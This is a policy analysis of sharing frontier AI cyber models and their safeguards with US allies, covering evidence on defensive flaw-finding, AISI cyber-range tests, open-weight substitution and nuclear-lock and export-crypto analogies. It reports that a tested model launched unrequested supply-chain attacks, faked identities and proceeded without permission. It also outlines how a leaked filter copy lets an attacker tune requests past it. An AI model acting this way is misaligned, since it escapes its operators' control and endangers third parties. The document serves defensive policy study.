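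The European figure is only an estimate of the total investment needed, and the Commission still has to consult member states and the European Investment Bank about how to pay for it. Spread over ten years, it is about €42 billion a year for everything from chip factories to open-source software. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard for European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

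Britain's £1.6 billion would cover only about 1% of the cost of staying at the frontier until 2030, even if that cost were $200 billion, the low end of the estimate that Belfield cited. Some of the money also goes to companies with American owners. The fund has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The same article reports that OpenAI pulled out of a planned British data-centre campus, citing regulation and high energy costs.

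Building also takes a long time. The Commission hopes to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which means between 2031 and 2033. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures Nolan cites from the research group Epoch AI. An ally that refused American systems this year would have to use weaker ones or Chinese open-weight models until its own were ready.

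There are cheaper ways to gain some independence. Sandra Wachter, of the University of Oxford, wants Europe to develop smaller, more efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would be worth the cost of a race. Smaller models might be enough for a hospital's paperwork, but they could be a poor choice for a cyber agency if the gap meant missing a flaw that an attacker found first. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested pooling computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, which would spread the cost but make each member depend on the others.

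A domestic model would also need its own safety system and staff to maintain it. The published plans concentrate on chips, data centres and companies. If an ally spends everything on the model and leaves the safeguards until later, it could end up with a system that nobody abroad can switch off but that is easier to misuse at home.

### How withholding strengthens the ally's case

Whenever Washington withholds a model, it gives allied politicians another reason to fund their own. France cited the June shutdown when it announced it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware. Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Minval Politika's Russian-language September article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

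A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were concluding they would work with the United States where they could. "We'll build around what we can't," he said. Cohere stands to gain if governments look for alternatives to American AI, but the G7 countries' behaviour fits his description. The G7 Research Group, which follows the summits, concluded that members intend to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation. In late June, with the controls still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica.

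Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, expects unilateral control to give the United States more leverage in the short term but push allies away in the longer term. That could become a cycle. An ally that can't get American models may turn to Chinese ones, and US officials may then see that ally as more likely to leak. An ally that builds a successful model of its own becomes a competitor, which gives officials who care about dominance a reason to withhold more.

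For now, Washington can largely ignore the danger. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. An official who withholds a model this year also gets the benefit immediately, and may have left the job by the time the allied data centres open.

The harm to the alliance probably depends more on uncertainty than on the length of any delay. An allied agency can plan around a rule that it will receive each model 30 days after the Americans do, but not around a letter that arrives on a Friday evening. Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, asked for something similar in the summer. He wanted trusted partners to help design the controls and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets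 imposed". A fixed delay would give US agencies the time they say they need to secure their systems and give allies less reason to leave.

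## Does sharing prevent misuse?

Sharing a safety system with an ally could reduce harm in three ways. Allied defenders could use the protected model to repair software before attackers exploit its flaws. Allied testers could find out what new models can do and warn people. Officials who have a protected model may be less likely to use an unprotected one. There is some evidence on each, but nobody has measured how many attacks sharing has prevented.

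### What allied defenders have found

In the best-documented example, Poland's national cyber incident response team, CERT Polska, used two OpenAI models to look for flaws in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik's network routers. CERT Polska describes its method and results in *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026).

The researchers built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines and chose which parts of the software to search. An AI agent then set up and reset the machines, read the compiled code, and wrote scripts to test suspected flaws. It did particularly well when it treated a login or connection as a series of steps and checked what happened if a user skipped, repeated or reordered them. People confirmed every suspected flaw on a real system. The researchers say that preparing the laboratory and checking the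 results were still most of the work.

They found six flaws. An attacker could combine two of them to take full control of a router without a password if its remote-login service was open to the internet. The Shadowserver Foundation counted at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with that service open on 5 September, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication*. The foundation didn't check how many had the flaws.

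Attackers had been using this method to break in since at least 2 September, three days before CERT Polska published its list of the flaws (CERT Polska, 2026). CERT Polska confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stop the attacks it saw. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that sharing a model with an ally prevented harm.

How much harm it prevented depends on how the attackers learned about the flaws, which CERT Polska doesn't explain. If they found the flaws independently, the Polish team helped fix a problem that criminals were already exploiting. But they may have worked out the flaws from the fixes, as other people did once the fixes were public. In that case, releasing the fixes put owners who were slow to install them at risk.

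The EU's results are less dramatic. ENISA used an OpenAI model to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a tool for tracking vulnerabilities. An attacker could potentially reuse an old account-recovery link to reset someone's password and take over their account, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*.

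In ENISA and CERT-EU's November review of 27 projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed, which suggests that checking the models' reports wasn't a waste of their time. But OpenAI doesn't say how many issues the models raised in total. If they raised 100, maintainers assessed nearly all of them, but if they raised 1,000, the 88 might have been the easiest to confirm and most of the rest could be wrong. The 95% also combines results from several companies' models, so it doesn't measure Daybreak's accuracy alone. It also doesn't show how many flaws the models missed, or whether an ordinary code-checking tool would have found the same ones.

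The main figure published for NATO is its monthly token count, which measures only how much it uses the models. Dylan Browne of the NCIA called such models "a generational leap in cyber security", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, but neither he nor OpenAI gave any results in the announcement. OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, an exercise in which participants built AI agents and used them in cyber operations. OpenAI reported no findings from France, Germany or Ukraine, whose agencies may have good reasons to keep theirs secret.

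Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes Paul Chichester of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the government is finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. He is well placed to know, but he didn't give a number.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a patch and the machine's owner installs it. Anthropic's early figures for Project Glasswing, reported in the security newsletter Risky Business, show how far repair can lag behind discovery. Six weeks after the launch, researchers and partners had found 23,019 flaws in open-source software, of which 6,202 were serious or looked serious. People had confirmed more than 1,500 of the serious ones, and almost 100 of those, fewer than one in 15, had patches. That share has probably risen since.

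Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers used to struggle with worthless AI-written reports and now face a flood of genuine ones. He dates the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began giving defenders these models.

Installation can take even longer. In an ENISA survey, 45% of the EU companies that manage other organisations' IT took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Even if an allied agency finds a flaw and the supplier fixes it within a week, a hospital that relies on one of these companies could still be exposed three months later.

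Sharing has improved allied defence, at least in the cases that agencies have described, but by an unknown amount. User vetting, which is part of the safety system, contributed to this. It lets a developer more safely offer permissive models such as GPT-5.5-cyber, one of the models CERT Polska used. But neither the Polish team nor ENISA had to inspect a filter to find these flaws, so their work supports the case for hosted deployment more than the case for audits.

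### What AISI learned from early access

In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps (Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). The simulation had no active defenders or defensive tools, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*).

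AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy, with help from the NCSC and the American security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing secret commercial research, with separate sections for office work, management and research, and automated protection on its machines. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

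Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login for it. Its goal was to obtain the hash of the research section's administrator password. On Windows, an attacker can often use the hash in place of the password. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. It published the results on 1 December. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

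| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so AISI could say with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network. Its success rate on a different network is much less certain. A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking in. There were no human defenders, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to start some future runs outside the network and others inside it.

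AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, because better tools or a human guide might make the models more effective. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The mistake was useful because the British government now knows that its own experts had underestimated the pace of progress.

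The test results AISI published in September matter more to the security officer, who worries about a model going beyond the systems she assigns it. In 29.2% of simulated runs with OpenAI's cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, The Next Web reported. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. An agency that upgraded from Sol to Astra would get a better tool for finding flaws, but perhaps also one more likely to attack something outside its assignment. Her office would have the filters on and different tasks, so the 29.2% doesn't predict the rate there, but she can use the results to decide what to test.

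### Whether the findings changed a release

There is no public evidence that any of AISI's findings delayed or stopped a release in 2026. OpenAI's system card for Astra described outside tests in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model sometimes asked for permission and continued without getting it, and OpenAI knew about this behavior when it released the model.

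OpenAI also seems to have reached its "Critical" rating without AISI. When OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out that level, it cited its own preliminary evaluations. The Zero Energy results support the rating, but AISI published them after all three models were on the market. AISI may have run the tests and told OpenAI the results earlier. A finding can also lead a developer to strengthen a filter without changing the release date, and outsiders might never hear about it.

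The findings had a clearer effect on advice to defenders. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, said none of the advice was new but it had become more urgent. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had responded similarly in August to the incidents in which models escaped their tests, calling for strong safeguards and real-time oversight (UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026)). Such advice prevents attacks only if people follow it, and the ENISA survey suggests that many will be slow to do so.

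Better knowledge is also the benefit that depends most on access to the safety system itself, since AISI needed versions with the safeguards off. The case for giving allied testers access therefore looks stronger than the case for giving it to every allied agency, even though testers' access affects actual attacks only indirectly.

Other allies are starting similar work. The European Commission has confirmed that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the agency is building its own testing platform with the Commission's research centre. A second team might catch mistakes like the one in Zero Energy's router. But TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that ENISA is not a large organisation. AISI also fears that models could soon become too capable for new simulations before the simulations are finished. Allied institutes could save each other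 months by sharing them.

### The substitution problem

If a thief gets into the security officer's account and the filter blocks his request for a working attack, he can download an open-weight model, remove any refusals it has, and ask that model instead. He loses only whatever extra help the officer's model could have given him beyond the open-weight one.

AISI's July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared open-weight and closed models on the same 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. To estimate the lag, AISI looked for the closed model that each open-weight model matched and counted the months between their releases.

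GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, was released in June and did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the long attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. That puts open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

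The models' safeguards were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, so the testers asked again. A long attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek and $85 with either Claude model, but DeepSeek's attacks didn't get as far.

Lawyers at the British firm Mishcon de Reya conclude that a supplier's safeguards constrain only people who follow the rules. They think restricting defenders' tools adds almost no safety against foreign states or insiders. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* similarly argues that open-weight models are already extremely useful for some offensive work.

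This argument is persuasive for attacks that an open-weight model can already carry out. It is much weaker for the newest capabilities, because models released a few months apart can differ greatly in skill. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it completed. A thief who had to settle for the model two months older might have failed.

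The length of the gap is also uncertain. AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the big advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If they did and the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would have caught up with those models between August and November, and would reach Astra's level between January and April 2027. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, but no later estimate of the gap seems to be public.

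Sharing does little to close unguarded routes to misuse. If France's cyber agency gets Astra, its staff may stop using an open-weight model, which would remove one source of accidents, but everyone else can still download GLM-5.2. Safeguards on a shared model can prevent misuse, such as by a thief who steals an agency's login, but that isn't a benefit of sharing, because without sharing there would be no login to steal.

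### Are a few months enough?

Supporters of sharing can reply that a gap of a few months is valuable if defenders use it. AISI calls this gap "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards.

The slower companies in ENISA's survey would use up most of that time. With a four-month gap, a company that takes three months to install a patch leaves others one month to find the flaw, confirm it, and write and test the fix. A seven-month gap would leave them four months, which seems manageable for a well-funded supplier but difficult for volunteers with hundreds of reports to read.

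Allies also lose preparation time while waiting for access. The EU got OpenAI's tool in July after months of requests. If the preparation time began with GPT-5.5 in April, about three months had passed by then, leaving one to four months.

In *Security and Vendor response*, published by the advocacy group OpenUK, Karan Saini describes the argument that attackers need only hours to turn a published fix into a working attack. Some companies therefore give fixes to paying subscribers or vetted members before telling the public. An allied agency with this early access would be better protected, but Saini worries that the security of free software will come to depend on who has paid or been admitted.

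CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Google estimate that attackers now exploit a newly disclosed flaw, on average, seven days before its patch appears. In 2018 they took 63 days. Faster patching will also cause more outages, according to people who advised ENISA (2026), because updates sometimes break things.

A few months are probably enough for an agency to repair software it writes and runs itself, and may be enough for a large supplier that can push updates to its customers automatically. They help a company on a three-month patching cycle only if the ally gets the model early and the supplier writes the fix quickly. For such companies, funding maintainers and faster installation might prevent more harm than another month of access to a better model.

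### How to measure the effect

Serious break-ins are too rare for a comparison of agencies with and without access to show whether access reduces them. Suppose, using invented figures, that one agency in ten has a serious break-in each year and access cuts that to one in 20. Researchers would need about 870 agencies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, far more than the number of national cyber agencies among America's allies.

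Repair times would be easier to study, because every agency has flaws to fix. Allies already wait months for access, so developers could draw lots to decide which agencies get it first. Researchers could then compare how long the early and late groups took to install a fix on all their machines after discovering a flaw. Without a lottery, the most skilled agencies are likely to get access first, and they would probably repair flaws faster anyway. The study should also concentrate on software the agencies write themselves. When CERT Polska finds a flaw in RouterOS, MikroTik's fix protects agencies in both groups, so a comparison based on RouterOS would miss much of the benefit.

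That study would measure the model's value. Researchers could run drills with stolen logins to learn whether the safeguards prevent misuse and whether letting an ally inspect them makes any difference. A hired team would take over a real user's account at each agency and try to build an attack on a dummy target. Half the agencies would have the right to test the filter and see the monitor's alerts, while the other half would rely on the developer. The researchers would record how far the intruders got and how long it took anyone to notice.

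## Does showing safeguards to allies weaken them?

In that study, half the agencies would learn how the filter and the monitor behave, and an employee at any of them could lose or sell that information. An American official might fear that the researchers had made the next real attack easier. The more a safeguard relies on attackers not knowing how it works, the more such a leak would help them.

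### Ciphers and filters

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key has to be secret, and users can change it whenever they like. Engineers now apply the same principle to most computer security. Too many people know a system's design for it to stay secret forever, and outside experts who can read the design often find faults before criminals do.

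The US standards agency followed this principle when it chose the cipher that now protects most online banking. In a public competition that ended in 2000, cryptographers from many countries tried to break each other's designs. Anyone can read how the winning cipher works, but an attacker without the key still has at least 2^128 possible keys to try, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion.

A request filter is a program that has learned from examples to score each request, and it blocks those that score too high. It has no secret key. Suppose it blocks anything above 0.8, and a thief using a stolen login at an allied agency requests a working attack, which scores 0.93 (both numbers are invented). He sees only that the filter blocked him. He can reword the request and try again, but each failure goes into a log, and after a dozen somebody may close the account.

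With a copy of the filter, he could practise at home:

1. He scores his request and gets 0.93.
2. He uses the filter's internal numbers to calculate which words raise the score most.
3. He changes those words, keeps whatever lowers the score, and repeats this until he gets below 0.8.
4. He sends the finished request to the real system once.

The developer's staff never see the failures that would have warned them. A written description of the filter would help him much less, because he couldn't do the calculation in step 2.

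After a leak, AI safeguards are harder to restore than a cipher but easier than a secret recipe, which can't be made secret again once a competitor has it. A developer can retrain its filter, much as a bank can issue new keys, but retraining takes longer. A new filter trained on mostly the same examples may also have some of the old one's weak spots, whereas a new key has nothing in common with the old key.

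Secrecy gives a filter limited protection, because anyone with an account can study it from outside. In June 2026, outside researchers found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 without privileged access to them, which led to the shutdown. Withholding a design from allies probably slows attackers down, but it can't be a developer's main defence.

Some parts of a safety system do work like ciphers. The hardware key that a Daybreak user plugs in, the signature in an attestation and the hashes that protect a log all use public mathematics, and their secrets, if they have any, are easy to replace. A developer could show an ally all of that code at little risk, as long as it kept the signing keys secret.

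### Comparing kinds of safety work

Bucknall and colleagues suggest judging how risky safety work is to share by asking whether it could advance dangerous capabilities, help the partner catch up, expose secrets or give the partner an opening to do harm. Some safety methods also improve models more generally. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made them more useful as well as safer. The secrets may also be about something other than AI, since researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage an AI attack could do to it.

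They then compare four kinds of work. The table summarises their main points.

| Kind of work | Example | Main risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors see a data centre's security, or a partner hides a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Check only agreed claims, and build the tools in public with rewards for finding flaws |
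| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the rules to suit their own companies | Write down what everyone already knows, and avoid national-security topics |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with them | Share general tools, such as AISI's testing software Inspect |
| Evaluations | A joint test of a model's cyber skills | Testers need privileged access, and their methods could help someone build a more dangerous model | Test less sensitive things, such as bias, or keep the test questions private |

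Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Verification is easier because an inspector only has to confirm what the developer has already said. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory with sensors of a fixed, certified resolution, so that visitors see only what the treaty allows. Similarly, an ally that checks a filter's hash can confirm which filter is running without seeing how it works. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what all the participants already know.

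Evaluations are harder to share because anyone trying to build a model with a dangerous skill could use a good test of that skill to measure their progress. Testers' techniques for getting the best results from a model can also be useful to them. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since added it to their models' standing instructions.

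Bucknall and colleagues judged these risks rather than measuring them, and they didn't try to estimate the benefits of each kind of work, so a riskier area could still be the better choice. They say governments shouldn't avoid work on evaluations and infrastructure.

The paper is about rivals, and the risks look different between allies. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, so allies already do some of the work that would be hardest for the United States and China. An ally is also less likely than a rival to plant a backdoor. The US government might welcome improvements to an ally's models, although an American developer might not if the ally has a competitor like Mistral.

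The danger of exposing secrets changes much less. A foreign spy who can't get into OpenAI may get into a ministry in Warsaw, and the document he steals there will be just as useful to him. So with a close ally, the most important question about any document is how much it would help an attacker if it leaked.

### Nuclear weapon locks

The United States has faced a similar choice about the locks on nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from using the weapon. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among those it is meant to stop, but says the original motivation was concern about America's allies. In the early 1960s, many American nuclear weapons were at bases in Europe. President Kennedy's order on the locks was titled "Permissive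 Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", according to Interhack's transcription, *National Security Action Memorandum 160*.

The United States didn't always share its nuclear safety technology with other nuclear-armed countries, and Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why. Sharing it with all of them would seem sensible, because an accident with their weapons could also start a war.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, to the Soviet Union, its main enemy. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Ding's research, explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war. The early locks were also simple enough for the Americans to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

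Britain got far more help, including missiles from a stock that it shares with the United States. But its missile submarines have no PALs, as Gower (2019) explains in *United Kingdom*. Gower is a retired admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence. Each prime minister writes orders to the submarine commanders in a letter to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. If the weapons needed a code from London, a commander might be unable to carry out those orders. Even a very close ally can have a good reason not to want a safeguard that the supplier is willing to share.

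For most of the 1960s, the United States gave France no help with its nuclear weapons because American officials feared an arms race in Europe. President Nixon secretly changed this policy in 1970. The next year his administration settled on "minimal" aid, which covered nuclear safety, computer exports and more reliable versions of existing missiles, according to *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011). Officials argued more about the missiles than about advice on safety. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called such steps a "political gesture to Paris" that didn't require a major change of policy towards other countries (quoted in *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, Wilson Center).

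The French also wanted help with warheads, which US law restricted. Kissinger discussed a way round this called "negative guidance", in which the Americans would look at what the French were doing and tell them when it was wrong. Burr compares it to a game of 20 questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, so the Americans could have revealed a lot without handing over any drawings. It isn't clear when the French got such help. In 1975 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a senior American official, was still telling them that the law was a barrier.

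Anyone who uses a filter can learn which requests it blocks by trying them. An ally with unlimited tests could learn a great deal about the filter without seeing its code, and so could a spy who stole the ally's results.

People can reveal as much in conversation as in documents. Richard Ullman, the political scientist who revealed the French programme in 1989, interviewed more than 100 former officials. According to the Wilson Center, the officials had no confidence that anyone knew what American scientists told French colleagues over lunch once the scientists had permission to talk. A British tester and an OpenAI engineer who spend weeks on the same problem may also say more than their contract allows.

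The United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not help it lock them. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on the effort since 2001, including on helicopters and night-vision goggles. American officials had debated sharing permissive action links (PALs), which keep a weapon locked until the right code is entered, but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. The Pakistanis worried that American technology in their warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch".

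Ding attributes the mixed record to large differences in how complex safety devices are. Another country can build its own version of a simple device from the general idea alone, but a complex one may require engineers from both countries to work together for a long time, which creates many more chances to give away weapon secrets. Early PALs were not very different from ordinary combination locks, but designers later buried them deep inside the warhead so that a thief couldn't bypass them. That made them much harder to explain without also explaining the warhead.

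AI safeguards may be changing in the same way. An ally's engineers could grasp the idea of a text filter in an afternoon and train one on their own examples. But Astra's activation classifiers detect patterns inside the model, so an OpenAI engineer couldn't explain one thoroughly without also explaining something about Astra. If Ding is right, a developer should worry little about sharing the idea of an activation classifier but be much more careful about sharing a working one.

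The comparison with nuclear locks has limits. All four countries had their own weapons by the time the United States considered this help, so a lock wouldn't have given any of them a bomb. Most allies have no frontier model, and sharing a model's trained refusals means sharing the model too. A PAL's task is also much simpler than a filter's, because it stops everyone without the code, whatever their reasons. A filter has to judge whether each request is harmful, and will sometimes be wrong even if nobody has studied it.

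Attackers can also practice on a filter far more easily than on a nuclear weapon's lock, because anyone who can open an account can test a filter, while a thief must first get hold of a weapon. Secrecy is therefore less valuable for filters than it was for later PALs, since attackers will learn a good deal through testing.

### Export-grade encryption

A government can give allies a weaker version of a safeguard instead of refusing to share it. The United States did this with encryption for much of the 1990s. Its rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies that wanted to sell software abroad usually had to make a weaker edition. A web browser for American customers could use 128-bit keys to scramble messages, while the foreign edition used 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the American edition had about 300 trillion trillion (2^88) times as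 many.

The government dropped most of these limits in 2000. But many companies left the weak "export-grade" option in their software so that new servers could still communicate with old foreign browsers. In 2015 researchers published two attacks that took advantage of it. The one called FREAK works like this:

1. An American customer's browser asks her bank's server for strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the same network intercepts the message and changes it to ask for the export-grade option.
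3. The server still supports that option, so it sends back a weak 512-bit key for the two computers to use in setting up the connection.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
5. The attacker works out the secret half of the key and reads the customer's messages.

In the 1990s, step 5 would have taken a large team and a lot of computers. By 2015 it took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers also used the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could break it in advance. The National Security Agency's website was one of the vulnerable sites.

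The other attack, Logjam, targeted a different method of agreeing keys in a similar way. It exploited a flaw in the shared rules for setting up connections, so a browser could be vulnerable without having a bug of its own. Because many servers used the same large number in their calculations, an attacker could do most of the work once and then break individual connections fairly quickly.

American customers were supposed to have the strong edition, but the weak one put them at risk 15 years after the government stopped requiring it. A developer that gave its allies a weaker filter could create the same kind of problem, because it would have to keep both filters running and a thief would try to make the server treat him as an ally. Developers already run some of this risk by relaxing the filters for vetted users. An error in the account records that labeled an ordinary user as vetted would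 have much the same effect as step 2.

With AI, however, the weak version should be easier to remove. Millions of people and companies owned the browsers and servers of 2015, and some never installed updates. In a hosted deployment, the developer owns the servers, so it can delete an old filter for every customer in an afternoon. It would lose this advantage with local deployment, because each ally would have to update its own copy.

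The US government wanted foreign encryption to be weak enough for its intelligence agencies to break. An AI developer has no such reason to want a weak filter on an ally's model, and would probably take some of the blame for any misuse. Neglect is more likely to weaken an ally's filter, for example if American customers always get updates first.

The encryption case also provides little evidence about whether to keep filters secret. Export-grade keys were weak because they were short, and everybody knew their length. The case doesn't support publishing the strong version of a filter, though it is good evidence against giving allies a deliberately weaker one.

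### What a developer could show

The table sorts the parts of a safety system by how much an attacker would gain from seeing them.

| Part | What an attacker would gain | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Log formats, incident definitions and general vetting rules | Very little | Anyone |
| Code for attestation and tamper-evident logs | Very little, if the signing keys stay secret | Anyone |
| Incident reports | Any flaw that the developer hasn't repaired | Affected allies at once, and everyone after the repair |
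| General testing tools and overall scores | A rough idea of which models are weakest | Anyone |
| Test questions on dangerous skills, and ways to get the best out of a model | A way to measure and improve a dangerous model | Named testers |
| A written description of a filter | Some help in disguising requests | Named testers; wider release is doubtful |
| The monitor's thresholds and delays | How much he can do, and for how long, before it reacts | A few testers on the developer's premises |
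| A working copy of a filter or monitor | Unlimited practice in private | Doubtful, even for an ally |
| Trained refusals and activation classifiers | The model itself, or details of how it works | Testers who use them over a network |

Bucknall and colleagues make a similar distinction for the security of model weights. They think countries could agree on general standards for protecting weights while each company keeps its specific measures confidential.

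The security officer in Warsaw can get most of what she needs from the safer rows of the table. She wants to know whether the filter would stop a thief, and she would learn more about that from test results and an attestation than from the code. An expert could read the millions of numbers inside a learned filter and still not know which requests it would miss.

But her tests also reveal information about the filter. If her team sends 3,000 harmful requests and sees whether the filter blocks each one, the team could learn up to 3,000 bits of information. If the team sees only the total number of misses, it learns less than 12 bits, because there are 3,001 possible totals and 2^12 is 4,096. The total is enough to calculate the miss rate. The developer could receive the individual misses and use them to repair the filter. The officer would have to trust that the total was right, or run the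 test on a protected machine that neither side could alter.

### Testing the doubtful cases

The hardest decisions are about written descriptions and working copies of filters. An institute such as AISI could settle much of the argument with an experiment:

1. The developer supplies a filter that it is about to replace, so that a leak would do less harm.
2. The institute recruits 15 skilled teams and draws lots. Five teams get ordinary access to the filter, five also get a written description, and five get a working copy.
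3. Every team tries to get the same set of requests past the filter, and the institute records how long each team takes.
4. The teams try their successful requests on the replacement filter.

Even with only ten teams, a large effect would be obvious. If the description made no difference, all five teams that had it would beat all five with ordinary access only about once in 252 experiments. A small effect would be easy to miss, but it would matter less. Step 4 would test how far retraining resembles changing a key. If hardly any of the requests worked on the replacement filter, the developer could let allies inspect each filter as soon as it was retired.

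The developer would still have to decide how much of a speedup for attackers is too much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers need 40 days to find a new way past a filter, and the developer then takes 10 days to notice and block it. Attackers would have a working method for 10 days in every 50, or 20% of the time.

| | Design stays secret | Design leaks and attackers need only 20 days |
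|---|---|---|
| Repair takes 10 days | 20% | 33% |
| Allied testers help cut repair to 5 days | 11% | 20% |

If the design leaks, sharing it has no net effect on security when repair time and attackers' search time fall by the same proportion, as they do here, where both halve. If the design doesn't leak, any faster repair is a gain. The developer could estimate the search time from the experiment and check its own incident records to see whether it repairs flaws sooner when outsiders report them.

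The top row shows the case to avoid, in which an ally studies the design but reports nothing back. This adds the risk of a leak without making repairs any faster. A developer could therefore reasonably make continued access depend on the ally's testers reporting what they find.

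## Who controls the system after it is handed over?

A developer that makes access depend on the ally's testers reporting what they find needs a way to end that access. The ally will see this power as a threat, because the developer could use it for other reasons, or a US official could order the developer to use it. If the ally gets a copy that nobody abroad can shut off, the developer cannot stop misuse of that copy.

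Hosted and local deployment are opposite answers to this problem. In a mixed form, the ally runs the model on its own computers but needs the developer to renew its licence:

1. The developer encrypts the model's weights before delivering them.
2. It signs a licence, which is a small file with an expiry date.
3. A protected chip in the ally's server checks the signature and the date, and only then decrypts the weights.
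4. Before the licence expires, the ally sends the records that the contract requires, and the developer signs a new licence.

If the server has no internet connection, somebody can carry the licence in on a disk. The developer could also license a filter separately from the model. The scheme depends on the chip, and an ally that physically holds the server might eventually bypass it.

| | Hosted deployment | Local deployment | Mixed form |
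|---|---|---|---|
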